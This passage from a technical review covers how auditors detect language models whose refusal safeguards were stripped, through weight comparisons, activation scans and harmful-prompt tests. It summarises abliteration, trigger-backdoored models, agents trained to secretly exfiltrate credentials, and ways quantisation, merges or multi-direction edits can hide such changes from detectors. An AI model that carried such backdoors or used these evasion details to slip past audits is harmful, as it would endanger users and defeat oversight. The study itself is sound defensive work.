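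An auditor can use the sign to tell whether the model's matrices write less along r than they used to. A decrease is much better evidence of abliteration than E1 alone. It still isn't evidence of how the model behaves, because later training can restore refusal through a different mechanism while the old edit remains in the weights.

### Using the difference to find new behaviour

E1 measures only how concentrated a difference is. Hurtado's measure was derived from the method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), which kept the directions of the difference and examined what they do. *Watch the Weights* mainly targeted models with a backdoor, which normally refuse harmful requests but comply when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Such a model lacks safeguards only for people who know the trigger, so testing it with ordinary harmful prompts would reveal little.

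The method decomposes the differences between the model and the original in the same two matrices of every layer, keeping the 20 largest directions from each matrix. While the model processes ordinary conversations, a monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It then flags any input that produces a value outside the recorded range, and widens the range to include that value. The idea is that fine-tuning on a trigger creates a direction that stays inactive until the trigger appears.

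The false positive rate falls as the monitor processes more inputs. For a single direction, the chance that the latest of n ordinary inputs sets a new maximum is about 1/n, and the chance that it sets a new minimum is the same. With t directions, the rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound drops below 1% after about 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger. In eight, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of the completions in which the trigger was present. In the ninth, which used a model with several triggers, it flagged 67% of completions and only 27% of prompts before the model began to answer. The researchers attribute this to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and had already widened the normal range. The monitor did much better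 in a rerun with other words. Across all nine setups, the false positive rate was between 0.2% and 0.7% on ordinary conversations and below 0.4% on a standard knowledge test.

Results were less consistent for models trained to forget a subject, where the monitor had to detect questions about the forgotten material. It flagged 91% of completions from a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95% from one trained to block harmful content, but only 36% from one trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

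These rates describe how well the method flags inputs to a model already known to be suspect, not how well it detects stripped models, and the tests included no abliterated ones. The monitor would probably work poorly on abliteration, which removes a response instead of adding one. If the edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream, the activations have almost no component along r for any prompt, harmful or not, so no prompt would produce an unusual value. The main direction of ΔW would still be r, but an auditor would have to recognise it by comparing it with the reference model's refusal direction.

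Zhong and Raghunathan also tried to interpret the directions without knowing what to look for. They ran a million conversations through three official chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction. The word "refusal" appeared in 5.5% of the descriptions for Llama 3.1, 5.4% for Qwen 2.5 and 1.6% for OLMo. So a developer's own safety training can leave visible traces in the difference between a chat model and its pretrained-only version. But this kind of search can find only behaviour that occurs in the conversations, and none of the descriptions mentioned politics, although between 1.7% and 3.7% of the OLMo training examples were political.

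### Twenty-three versions of one model

The amount of change to a model's weights does not seem to predict the loss of refusal, so a hub could not rely on flagging the most heavily altered uploads. The best evidence is DreamFast's *Gemma 4 E4B*, a practitioner's analysis that has not been peer reviewed. It compares 23 popular or recent variants of a small Google model with the official release, using the open-source toolkit Abliterlitics. Most of the variants are abliterations, but some are fine-tunes and one is an edit with a different target.

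The comparison recorded which of the model's 719 tensors, the blocks of numbers that store its weights, had changed. DreamFast then gave every variant 400 harmful requests and had a language model judge whether it complied. The official model complied with 30.8% of the requests, mostly because it complied with all 100 that asked for copyrighted text. It complied with under 8% of the other 300.

DreamFast sorted the variants into six families by the kinds of tensor that had changed:

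| Part of the model changed | Variants | Tensors changed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention output only | 3 | 21–29 | 91.0–95.5% |
| attention output and last feed-forward matrix | 10 | 34–84 | 33.5–99.3% |
| several attention matrices and last feed-forward matrix | 1 | 89 | 100% |
| feed-forward block and related gates | 1 | 152 | 85.8% |
| full fine-tune | 4 | 294 | 34.5–95.5% |
| nearly every kind of tensor | 4 | 345–381 | 30.8–72.0% |

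The variant with the fewest changed tensors, 21, complied with 93.8% of the requests, while a variant with 381 changed tensors complied with only 72.0%. DreamFast attributes the lower rate to the heavier edit, which it says damaged the model too badly for it to comply consistently. The model's score on school mathematics problems did fall by 21 percentage points. But 112 of its responses counted as refusals and only 63 were empty or cut off, so empty or cut-off responses can't account for all the refusals.

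Another variant had changes in exactly the same 381 tensors, but the average change per tensor was about 7.5 times smaller than in the damaged variant, so the number of changed tensors alone is a poor measure of how much somebody altered a model. This variant complied with 30.8% of requests, the same as the official model, although its uploader claims an uncensored lineage. The size of a change doesn't show whether it removed refusals either. DreamFast measured how far each variant's predictions on harmless prompts had shifted from the official model's, and found almost the same tiny shift in this variant (0.0017), which had lost none of its refusals, as in the one with 21 changed tensors (0.0021), which had lost nearly all of them.

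DreamFast argues that the family predicts the outcome better than the number of tensors does. That may be true of damage to general ability, but compliance rates vary too widely within some families for the family to help much in detecting lost refusal. The maker of one of the ten variants in the second family used the same technique as abliteration to remove hedging and neutrality instead of refusal. That variant complied with 33.5% of the requests, close to the official model's rate. It is a real example of why E1 is unreliable on its own, since a concentrated edit to the usual matrices left refusal almost unchanged.

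E1 is undefined for a matrix that nobody changed, because the formula gives 0/0. Only about seven of the 21 tensors changed in the lightest edit lie in the middle third of the model, where Hurtado's measure would cover roughly 30 matrices. If the unchanged matrices counted as 0, the average could hardly exceed a quarter, even if every edit had rank one. Leaving them out would avoid this. An auditor has to decide how to treat unchanged matrices before comparing scores.

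Comparing weights worked very well for finding copies. Two variants from different accounts had identical weights, and another two were almost identical, with neither uploader crediting the other. A hub that has already confirmed one stripped model can therefore recognise an exact copy under any name. The identical pair complied with 99.3% and 98.5% of the requests, so gaps of about a percentage point between variants' behavioural scores don't indicate a real difference. Comparing the weights of all 23 variants took 52 minutes without a graphics processor, whereas generating the answers to the harmful prompts took 12 hours with one.

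### Fine-tuning leaves a fainter trace

An abliterated model has a recognisable weight difference because its maker chose the direction to remove. But fine-tuning on harmful examples changes whichever weights reduce the training error, and many different changes can stop a model from refusing. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models this way, each with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, using rank-16 LoRA and up to 100 harmful examples. Training on 100 examples brought refusal close to zero in all six.

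They report that the "enrichment" of the weight difference along the refusal direction was 2.1 to 2.5 times its enrichment along a random direction. They give no formula for enrichment, so the figure could refer to the length of rᵀΔW or to its square. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, an ideal abliteration would score about 64 on the first definition and 4,096 on the second. A score of 2.5 means that the refusal direction accounts for about 0.15% of the difference's squared size on the first definition and 0.06% on the second. Under either definition, that is more than chance would give, but an auditor looking for a main component along r would not find one.

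The concentration of the difference in its largest pieces is little help either. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 100 examples with different proportions of harmful material. The two largest pieces held 64.5% to 66.9% of the squared size when none of the examples were harmful, and 68.5% to 68.9% when all of them were. The ranges don't overlap, but there were only three runs of each kind, all with the same settings, and a different learning rate or training length could easily shift the share by more than the gap. In another of their experiments, training for eight passes through the data instead of one moved the share by ten points. When only five of the 100 examples were harmful, the share was 65.2% to 66.9%, within the range for harmless training, even though a mixture with that proportion had reduced refusal from over 90% to 10% or less.

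These figures also limit the possible range of E1. If two pieces hold 66% of the squared size, the larger one must hold between 33% and 66%, so a harmless adapter could fall on either side of a threshold such as 0.5.

The weight difference contains information about lost refusal, but extracting it requires running the model. Lee and colleagues subtracted the two largest pieces of each matrix's difference and tested the model again. On four models that had been given short training runs on only the attention matrices, this brought refusal back to between 76% and 100%, while removing two random pieces never brought it above 26%. The random pieces were smaller, so the comparison doesn't prove that direction alone was responsible. On Llama-3.1-8B, with adapters covering all the main matrices, refusal after the repair fell from 85% when the model had been trained for one pass through the data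 to 34% when it had been trained for eight. A model that refuses again once its largest changes are removed probably lost its refusal through those changes, but one that doesn't may have been trained for longer.

Hurtado reports a more encouraging result for full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. In six Qwen models, E1 stayed high even as training removed refusal. But there were no harmless training runs for comparison, so it is unclear whether the high values came from the loss of refusal or from fine-tuning itself.

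*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a study of a different threat, shows why that comparison is essential. The team trained software agents that secretly send out a user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. For each poisoned agent, they trained a harmless twin from the same starting model, with the same recipe and conversations except for the poisoned half. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how far the values in each tensor had drifted from the starting model. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it is 0 when the distribution of values is unchanged and 1 when the two sets of values don't overlap.

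| Starting model | Largest drift, harmless twin | Largest drift, poisoned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 |

In both sizes, the poisoned agent's weights differed more from the official release than those of its harmless counterpart, even when the researchers compared versions with equal numbers of training steps. But the harmless 8-billion-parameter model's weights had changed four times as much as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model's, so any fixed threshold low enough to flag both poisoned agents would also flag a harmless model. The amount of change is informative only when compared with that of a matching harmless model.

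The same logic should apply to refusal removed by fine-tuning, although Pallakonda and colleagues didn't test that. The audit is demanding because the auditor has to know the suspect model's training recipe and carry out a second training run. The researchers note that a model card can misstate the recipe, and they didn't measure how closely the auditor's recipe has to match the real one. Their evidence is also thin, since it covers only two models from one family and one hidden behaviour.

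### Rounding in quantised copies

These comparisons are easiest with full-precision weights, but many repositories contain only quantised copies. Quantising rounds the weights, which adds an error to nearly every entry of ΔW. In the small example above, an error in one entry barely mattered, but a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has almost 17 million entries, and the errors add up.

A rough calculation shows how rounding can hide the edit. If r carries an average share of such a matrix's output, abliteration removes 1/4,096 of the matrix's squared size, or about 0.024%. Saving the edited matrix in a common 16-bit format adds an error of about 0.0002%, so E1 stays near 0.99. With simple 8-bit rounding, E1 would be about 0.9. At 4 bits, the error might be 0.5% of the squared size, about 20 times the edit, and E1 would drop to about 0.05. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then miss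 the model. A quantised copy of an intact model would score even lower, so rounding mainly causes missed detections rather than false alarms.

An auditor could still find the edit in principle. Random errors spread over all 4,096 pieces of the decomposition, and the largest piece holds only about a thousandth of the error's squared size. In this calculation, the piece from abliteration would have about 50 times the squared size of the next largest. Instead of relying on E1, an auditor could look for a single piece far larger than the rest, or measure the weights along r directly. Real rounding errors aren't perfectly random, and the refusal direction may carry more or less than an average share, so this needs testing on actual files. Hurtado's set of harmless models contains no quantised copies.

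The simpler solution is to test the full-precision parent, if the uploader names one. This assumes that the upload is only a quantised copy of that parent. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that whoever repackages a model can retrain it, just as the original publisher can. A hub could check by quantising the parent with the same software and settings and seeing whether the files match.

### Merges, adapters and the missing original

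Merging can hide abliteration or make a harmless model look suspicious. Suppose a merge combines equal parts of an abliterated model and a harmless fine-tune of the same official release. The merged model differs from that release by half the abliteration edit plus half the fine-tune's changes. If the fine-tune's changes have four times the squared size of the edit and are spread over many pieces, E1 falls from 1 to about 0.2, even though the matrix has lost half of its original output along r. Hurtado's combined test, which uses activations as well as weights, wrongly flagged two of nine harmless merges, compared with three of 26 ordinary fine-tunes. With so few merges, the difference could easily be chance.

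People also publish LoRA adapters without the model they modify. Multiplying an adapter's two thin matrices gives the weight difference directly (with the sign reversed), so an auditor does not have to subtract weights or account for rounding in the main model. But adapters have low rank by design, so a high E1 is even weaker evidence than it is for a complete model. The auditor also still needs the reference model to find r or to see how the adapter affects behaviour. A hub that scans only complete models would miss adapters, even though the smallest adapter can hold a rank-one edit.

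The remaining obstacle is identifying the reference model. Subtraction requires both models to have matrices of the same shape in the same places, and even a correctly named parent doesn't guarantee this. Seven of the 23 Gemma variants lacked some of the official model's tensors, and DreamFast had to fill them in from the original. If the uploader names no parent, a hub could compare the upload with every official release of the same shape and choose the closest. This should work for light edits but is less certain after heavy training.

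An honest mistake about which model is the parent doesn't necessarily ruin the comparison, but a deliberately false claim can. Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with its pretrained-only version instead of the official chat release. The difference included all the developer's instruction training as well as the abliteration, but E1 fell only from 1.0 to 0.77. He doesn't give the corresponding value for the intact chat model, so it is unclear how much of the 0.77 is due to the abliteration.

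For models with no identifiable parent, Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing the weights themselves instead of the difference from a parent's weights. Their monitor caught every trigger in some of the backdoored models and did little better than chance in others. Without the original to subtract, the largest components of a weight matrix mostly reflect pretraining and can obscure a small later edit.

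## Do a model's internal activations show that refusal has been removed?

Comparing weights can show that somebody edited a model, but not what the edit does when the model processes a request. To see that, an auditor can run the model and record its activations, the numbers in its residual stream. The auditor can do this without generating an answer, because in ordinary chat models the signs of refusal are already present by the end of the prompt.

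### Measuring the refusal gap

The auditor needs two sets of prompts that differ in harmfulness and as little else as possible. If the harmful prompts were all about weapons and the harmless ones all about cooking, the activations would differ by topic, and the auditor would learn little about refusal from comparing them. Hurtado took 500 harmful prompts from public benchmarks and paired each with a harmless request that starts with the same verb and is on a similar topic.

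For each prompt, he records the activations at the last token in every layer of the model's middle third. Let H be a layer's average over the harmful prompts and B its average over the harmless ones. In the reference model, the line from B to H, scaled to length one, is that layer's refusal direction r. The gap of any model is the distance between its own two averages along the reference model's r:

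gap = average over layers of r · (H − B)

The refusal gap ρ compares the candidate with the reference:

ρ = gap(candidate) / gap(reference)

An intact model scores about 1, and a model that has lost its refusal along r scores close to 0.

For example, suppose a single layer has a residual stream of only two numbers, and the reference model has B = (1, 2) and H = (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8) and the gap is 5. If a candidate has B = (1, 2) and H = (3, 1), its difference is (2, −1), its gap is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and ρ = 0.4/5 = 0.08. The candidate looks stripped, but its two averages are still about 2.2 apart, so its activations still differ between harmful and harmless prompts, only in a different direction.

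Hurtado found values of ρ between 0.04 and 0.24 in abliterated models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Abliteration also shrinks activations in general, which could reduce the gap without any specific loss of refusal, so he repeated the calculation with all activations scaled to the same length. ρ was still only 0.07 to 0.32.

The measure can also clear models that a weight comparison would flag. For example, Hurtado's model with an edit at right angles to r still refused harmful requests and had a ρ of about 0.99.

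Dividing by the reference model's gap matters because activations have different scales in different model families. Suppose one intact model has a gap of 5 and another has a gap of 60, and abliteration reduces each by 90%, to 0.5 and 6. A fixed threshold of 7 would catch both stripped models but also flag the intact model with a gap of 5. After the division, both stripped models score 0.1 and both intact models score 1. However, ρ measures refusal only relative to the official release, so an unaltered copy of a release that hardly refused anything would still score 1.

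### A scan that needs no reference model

An auditor who can't identify the official release can't calculate ρ. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, presents a tool called AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner), whose basic scan uses only the candidate. It finds a direction from the candidate's own activations and measures how cleanly the two groups of prompts separate along it:

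separation = (m₁ − m₂) / s

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts along the direction, and s is the typical spread within a group (the pooled standard deviation). If the averages are 12 and 4 and the spread is 2, the separation is 4. Dividing by the spread removes the differences in scale, so AMS can use fixed thresholds. A model passes with a separation above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2.

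AMS uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three contrasts. One contrast is between harmful and harmless content, and includes a pair that asks how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. The other two cover attempts to override a model's instructions and tasks that a model should refuse. For each contrast, the tool searches the layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth and uses the one with the largest separation. The scores below are for the contrast between harmful and harmless content.

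Messenger tested 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven were official chat models, two were pretrained-only, two were abliterated and three were uncensored fine-tunes. He also gave each model 20 harmful prompts and estimated its compliance rate by searching the start of each answer for typical refusal phrases.

Because Messenger had chosen the thresholds using these same models, he ran a leave-one-out test, which classifies each model using thresholds calculated from the other 13. It classified 10 of the 14 models correctly (71%). Two of the four errors arguably reflect mistakes in the expected labels. Messenger had expected a warning for an abliterated Llama, and the test classified it as critical. The official Mistral-7B-Instruct scored only 1.39, but it also complied with 95% of the harmful prompts, so the low score matched its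 behaviour. It would still be a false positive for a hub looking for removed safeguards. The other two errors were models that passed even though their safeguards had been removed.

With only 16 pairs, a score depends heavily on which prompts they contain. Messenger resampled the pairs 1,000 times to estimate a 95% confidence interval for each model and contrast. The median width was 3.4, and 26 of the 42 intervals included the pass mark of 3.5. High scores also tend to be inflated, since AMS finds the direction and measures the separation on the same prompts. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 8.37, above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger recommends relying on the lower end of the interval instead, but that lower end is below 3.5 for five of the seven official chat models.

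Across the 14 models, those with a larger separation tended to comply less (correlation −0.546), but a straight line explains only about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.423, and could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. The compliance rates are also rough. By this count, the official Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 57% of the harmful prompts despite a separation of 5.67.

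The 14 models included no harmless fine-tunes or merges, which a hub would have to tell apart from stripped models. On Hurtado's larger collection, which did include them, AMS missed most of the stripped models, while ρ caught most but raised more false alarms.

Unlike weight comparisons, activation measurements seem to survive quantising. Rounding Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits lowered its separation only from 5.67 to 5.42, and the uncensored model Dolphin-2.9 scored 1.32 both before and after, though these are only two models. That much rounding could make an abliteration completely undetectable with E1.

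### Four patterns of change

AMS can also compare a candidate with a stored baseline, a small file containing the official model's directions and separations. The candidate fails if the cosine between its direction and the official one is below 0.8, or if its separation has changed by more than 20%. Messenger uses both kinds of scan to distinguish four classes of modification by whether the separation collapses and whether the direction rotates.

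| Model | Separation | Cosine with official direction | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, official | 5.67 | 1.00 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained-only | 0.69 | not given | 75% |
| Dolphin-2.9 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, abliterated | 3.33 | 0.55 | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it, official | 4.66 | 1.00 | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it, abliterated | 4.54 | 0.83 | 100% |
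| DarkIdol-1.2-Uncensored | 5.45 | little changed | 97% |

Messenger calls one class "training removal", although it mainly contains models that never had safety training. The two pretrained-only Llamas had separations of 0.69 and 0.48. Two versions of Dolphin, whose maker trained pretrained-only Llamas on conversations without refusals, had 1.32 and 1.38. A very low separation therefore can't show whether a model lost its safeguards or never had any.

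Some pretrained-only models also score high. In Messenger's full results, the pretrained-only Gemma-2-9b scored 5.29, higher than the official chat version. He explains the low scores by saying that a model without safety training never learns to represent harmful and harmless content differently. That may be true of these Llama models, but it can't be true of Gemma, so a high separation score in the Gemma family isn't evidence of safety training.

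In the abliterated Llama, the separation shrank and the direction rotated. Its cosine similarity with the official model's direction was 0.55 at the layer AMS selected and 0.30 at its lowest. This resembles the two-number example, where the difference along r had almost vanished and the remaining difference was in another direction. The model received a warning in the basic scan and clearly failed the comparison with the baseline.

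The abliterated Gemma shows rotation without collapse. Its uploader used a variant of the usual edit after finding that the usual one worked less well on Gemma 2, whose layers rescale their output before adding it to the residual stream. The compliance rate rose from 5% to 100%, but the separation hardly changed. Messenger checked 30 layers and found the scores of the official and abliterated models nearly indistinguishable, so scanning a different layer wouldn't help.

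He counts this model as caught by the comparison with the baseline, but by his own thresholds it should pass. Its average cosine across layers was about 0.84, and its separation had changed by about 15%. The cosine fell to 0.70 in some layers, so a stricter rule could catch the model. He didn't compare any harmless fine-tunes with their baselines, so his tests don't show whether such a rule would fail them too.

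*Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure* (Coslett, 2026) reports much larger deviations using a different kind of fingerprint. Coslett's company, Fall Risk AI, has applied for patents on methods of verifying which model is running. Hurtado describes the fingerprint as a measure of activation geometry that isn't tied to any particular direction. Coslett applied it to published models with refusal removed, which came from two families and were made with several different tools. Their deviations from the originals ranged from 7.6 to more than 2,300 times the limit for accepting a model as unchanged. This is good evidence that the models were edited, but not that they lost refusal, since a harmless fine-tune might also exceed the limit.

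Neither of Messenger's scans flagged DarkIdol-1.2-Uncensored, a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its separation never fell below 4.01 at any layer he checked, and its direction remained largely intact. Yet it complied with 19 of the 20 harmful prompts. The reported rate of 97% makes sense if one partial answer counted as half. Messenger suggests that the training may have changed only the last layers or the final step that turns activations into words, but he hasn't verified this.

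### Recognising harm without refusing

The DarkIdol result is easier to explain if representing a request as harmful and deciding to refuse it are separate processes. AMS's own results suggest that they are. The abliterated Llama (5.96) and Dolphin-2.9 (4.05) both passed on the contrast named "refusal capability", although both complied with more than 90% of harmful prompts. Despite its name, this contrast seems to measure whether a model's activations distinguish two kinds of request, not whether the model will refuse one of them.

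Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the distinction in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared the activations at the end of the user's message with those at the end of the template markers that follow it. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they used harmful requests that the models had answered and harmless ones that they had refused. At the end of the message, the activations grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the markers they grouped by whether the model refused it.

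To test cause and effect, the researchers asked Qwen2 whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations of harmless requests made the model answer "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This suggests that the refusal direction does not simply represent harmfulness, since it would then have pushed the answer towards "Certainly" too.

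They then fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. It began to accept new harmful requests, but its internal signal of harmfulness was almost unchanged. So a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, as DarkIdol appears to do. A detector that checks only for this signal would miss such a model.

The token at which AMS measures activations may explain some of its misses. Messenger's example code gives the scanner a prompt without a chat template. If his tests did the same, AMS measured the last token of the user's message, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations represent harmfulness rather than refusal.

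Measuring after the markers may not solve the problem, though. Zhao and colleagues report that the representation of refusal also changed little during the same fine-tuning, so ρ could stay high in a model that has learned to comply through changes in its last layers. Hurtado suggests adding a separate measure of harmfulness, but if fine-tuning leaves that signal intact, the measure would be the same before and after refusal disappeared.

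### Refusal in several directions

Both ρ and AMS summarise the difference between harmful and harmless prompts with one direction per layer, but refusal can involve many directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found "cones" of refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with non-negative weights, and any direction within it can affect refusal. The paper also found directions that control refusal independently of one another, so disabling one mechanism need not disable the rest.

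*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals were more similar to one another than to refusals caused by a model's limited abilities or an unclear request, so a direction calculated from harmful prompts should represent safety refusals reasonably well. However, several components of refusal remained after the researchers removed a direction.

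This makes ρ ambiguous. For example, suppose that refusal depends equally on two directions at right angles, and that the auditor's r lies halfway between them. If the reference model's difference is (4, 4), r is about (0.71, 0.71) and the gap is about 5.7. Removing the first component leaves (0, 4), which gives a gap of about 2.8 and a ρ of 0.5. With that same ρ, the model may refuse as often as before if either component is enough to trigger refusal, or it may have stopped refusing altogether if refusal requires both.

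The problem affects a large share of recent uploads, because the automated tool Heretic can remove refusal along several directions at once. Hurtado reports that a single direction captures only part of such an edit. Some Heretic models therefore keep a higher ρ than their behaviour would lead one to expect. A detector could measure several directions instead, but it would need a rule for how much loss in each one matters.

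### Decisions made during reasoning

Recording activations at the end of the prompt assumes that whether the model will refuse is largely determined by then. This assumption is less safe for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that refusal is determined at the boundary between prompt and response in ordinary chat models, but could be determined anywhere in the chain of thought in a reasoning model.

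Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that a model's written reasoning helps to sustain refusal. They tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that had learned to reason from the larger model DeepSeek-R1. Changing its activations reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the chain of thought fixed, and 70% when they removed it. The decision to refuse evidently depended on both the activations and the text the model had already written.

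This creates auditing errors in both directions. One reasoning model might have a normal gap at the end of the prompt and then reason its way to compliance, while another might have a reduced gap but recover its refusal while reasoning. The ratio may also become unstable. If the official release makes most of its decision later, its gap at the end of the prompt could be small, and dividing by a small number magnifies measurement errors.

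An auditor could record activations throughout the chain of thought, but Hurtado calls this an open problem. Two models given the same prompt soon write different text, so it is unclear which points in their reasoning to compare. The test would also be much slower, because each model would have to write out its reasoning for every prompt instead of only processing the prompt once.

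## How well do harmful-prompt tests identify them?

The most direct way to find out whether a model still refuses harmful requests is to give it some and measure how often it complies. This takes longer than recording the model's activations because the model has to write out its answers. The compliance rate depends on which requests the tester chooses, how the model generates its answers and what counts as a refusal.

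### From prompts to a compliance rate

Testers usually take prompts from several categories of harm, because a model may refuse to write malware and still help with fraud. Lin and colleagues took 55 prompts from CatQA, a public collection, drawing five at random from each of its 11 categories. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* used 50 new prompts, drafted by the language model DeepSeek R1 and then edited by hand. People who make uncensored models may have trained them on the public collections, and testing the models with the same prompts would then exaggerate how much refusal they had lost.

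*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports the largest of the recent tests. Young used 972 harmful prompts from four public collections and a collection of his own. He tested ten official releases, 42 abliterated versions he had made from them, and eight abliterated models published by others. He found that 44 of the prompts matched material used to make his own versions.

Next, each model answers the prompts through its own chat template. Young had every model pick the likeliest next token at each step, so that chance played little part, and stopped each answer at 512 tokens. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* sampled tokens partly at random and allowed up to 5,000 per answer. With random sampling, a model can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next, so a single answer may be unrepresentative. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), a study of refusal and vocabulary, collected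 ten answers to each prompt. The 512-token limit cut off about two thirds of the non-refusing answers from Young's abliterated models, so it is unknown how those answers would have ended.

The last step is to classify the answers, and there are three common ways to do it. The first, which takes the least compute, is to search for typical refusal phrases such as "I cannot". Lin and colleagues used a list of 227 phrases, and Young used 33. The second is to use a guard model, which is a language model trained specifically to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe, or as refusals. Young's main classifier was a guard model called WildGuard. The third is to give a general language model, such as GPT-5, written instructions for judging each answer.

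### Where the classifiers go wrong

The errors are easy to see in a harmless example, in which a tester asks for a bread recipe from a model that has learned to refuse all questions about baking bread.

| The model's answer | Phrase search | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with baking." | refusal | refusal |
| a full recipe that ends "I cannot recommend leaving the oven unattended" | refusal | compliance |
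| "I can't give baking instructions", followed by a full recipe | refusal | depends on the definition |
| a paragraph on the history of bread, without a recipe | compliance | refusal, though an indirect one |
| "flour flour flour flour", or nothing at all | compliance | neither |

The second answer shows the most common problem. Agnihotri and colleagues found that phrase searches overcount refusals because they flag stock disclaimers in answers that otherwise do what the user asked. Small language models used as judges tended to miss refusals that were indirect or mixed with partial help.

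Disclaimers inflate the refusal rate measured by a phrase list much more in stripped models than in intact ones. For the ten official releases, Young found a refusal rate of 82.8% with the phrase list and 80.2% with WildGuard. For the eight published abliterated models, the rates were 22.9% and 6.4%. The phrase list flagged about 1,780 of the abliterated models' answers, and WildGuard classified about 300 of those as refusals. Abliteration evidently removes refusals more thoroughly than it removes warnings, which often come late in a long answer.

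Searching only the start of each answer avoids the late warnings. When Young limited the phrase search to the first 100 tokens, its average for his own 42 abliterated models matched WildGuard's. The match was partly luck, because the two methods still differed by 7 percentage points on a typical model, but in both directions, so the differences cancelled out in the average.

Whether the third answer in the table is a refusal depends on how "refusal" is defined, so no classifier can settle it. *Which Words a Model Fears* counts any answer in which the assistant says it can't or won't help, even if it then provides the content, but doesn't count mere warnings. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* groups partial compliance with full compliance, so it would probably count the same answer as compliance. The second rule is more useful for finding removed safeguards, because a user who reads an apology first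 still gets the harmful content.

Tests also need a rule for scoring empty and garbled answers. A phrase search counts them as compliance because they contain no refusal phrase, while *Uncensored AI in the Wild* counts them as non-compliance. In that study they made up 3.2% of the modified models' answers and none of the official models', so either rule would have given much the same result. A badly damaged model can produce many more, as one Gemma variant that DreamFast tested did. Reporting unusable answers separately avoids having to count them as either compliance or non-compliance.

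Even a correctly identified non-refusal may be harmless. A second classifier, built for the HarmBench collection of prompts, labeled 75.1% of the non-refusals from Young's larger abliterated models harmful. The rest could be vague, mistaken or irrelevant. A study that counts only harmful answers will therefore report a lower rate than one that counts every non-refusal.

### How far to trust a judge

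*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested five language models as judges against 300 answers labelled by hand. On whether an answer complied with the prompt, GPT-5 agreed with the hand labels 99.7% of the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 97.3%, gpt-oss-120b 94.3%, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output 89.0%, and the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B only 68.3%. The low agreement for Llama-3.3-70B matters for other studies because Lin and colleagues used it, alongside GPT-4o, to score how harmful their models' answers were.

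GPT-5's 99.7% agreement looks almost too high, because people agree with each other less often. In the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, the two annotators gave the same label to 195 of 200 answers, or 97.5%. *Which Words a Model Fears* compared classifiers on another set of 2,250 answers, and two people agreed on 97.9% of those. A judge can exceed these rates when compared with one person if its instructions closely match that person's own rules, but it might agree less often with someone else.

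The most accurate of seven classifiers on those 2,250 answers was a guard model, GuardReasoner-8B, which agreed with the human label on 95.1%. It correctly classified 95.9% of the refusals and 94.2% of the other answers. If it were equally accurate on a stripped model that refuses 5% of harmful prompts, the measured refusal rate would be about 10% (0.05 × 0.959 + 0.95 × 0.058), twice the true rate. For an intact model that refuses 80%, the measured rate would be about 78%. Errors of this size make it hard to measure how much refusal is left in a thoroughly stripped model, but they would hardly ever make such a model look intact.

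Nobody knows whether guard models are equally accurate on abliterated models, whose answers may differ from those in the guard models' training data. Young had no human labels to check WildGuard against. A second guard model's labels mostly matched WildGuard's, but two classifiers with similar training can make the same mistakes.

A judge's accuracy in one study also doesn't reliably predict its accuracy in another. In the test by Agnihotri and colleagues, the refusal counts from a model they call GPT-oss correlated negatively with the human counts, even though gpt-oss-120b did well in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. The studies used different instructions and may have used different sizes of the model. The human check in the test by Agnihotri and colleagues also covered only ten prompts. GPT-5 was again the best judge in that test, with a correlation of about 0.98, compared with 0.75 for a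 phrase search. But correlation doesn't detect a constant error. A judge that counts ten too few refusals for every model would still correlate perfectly with the true counts.

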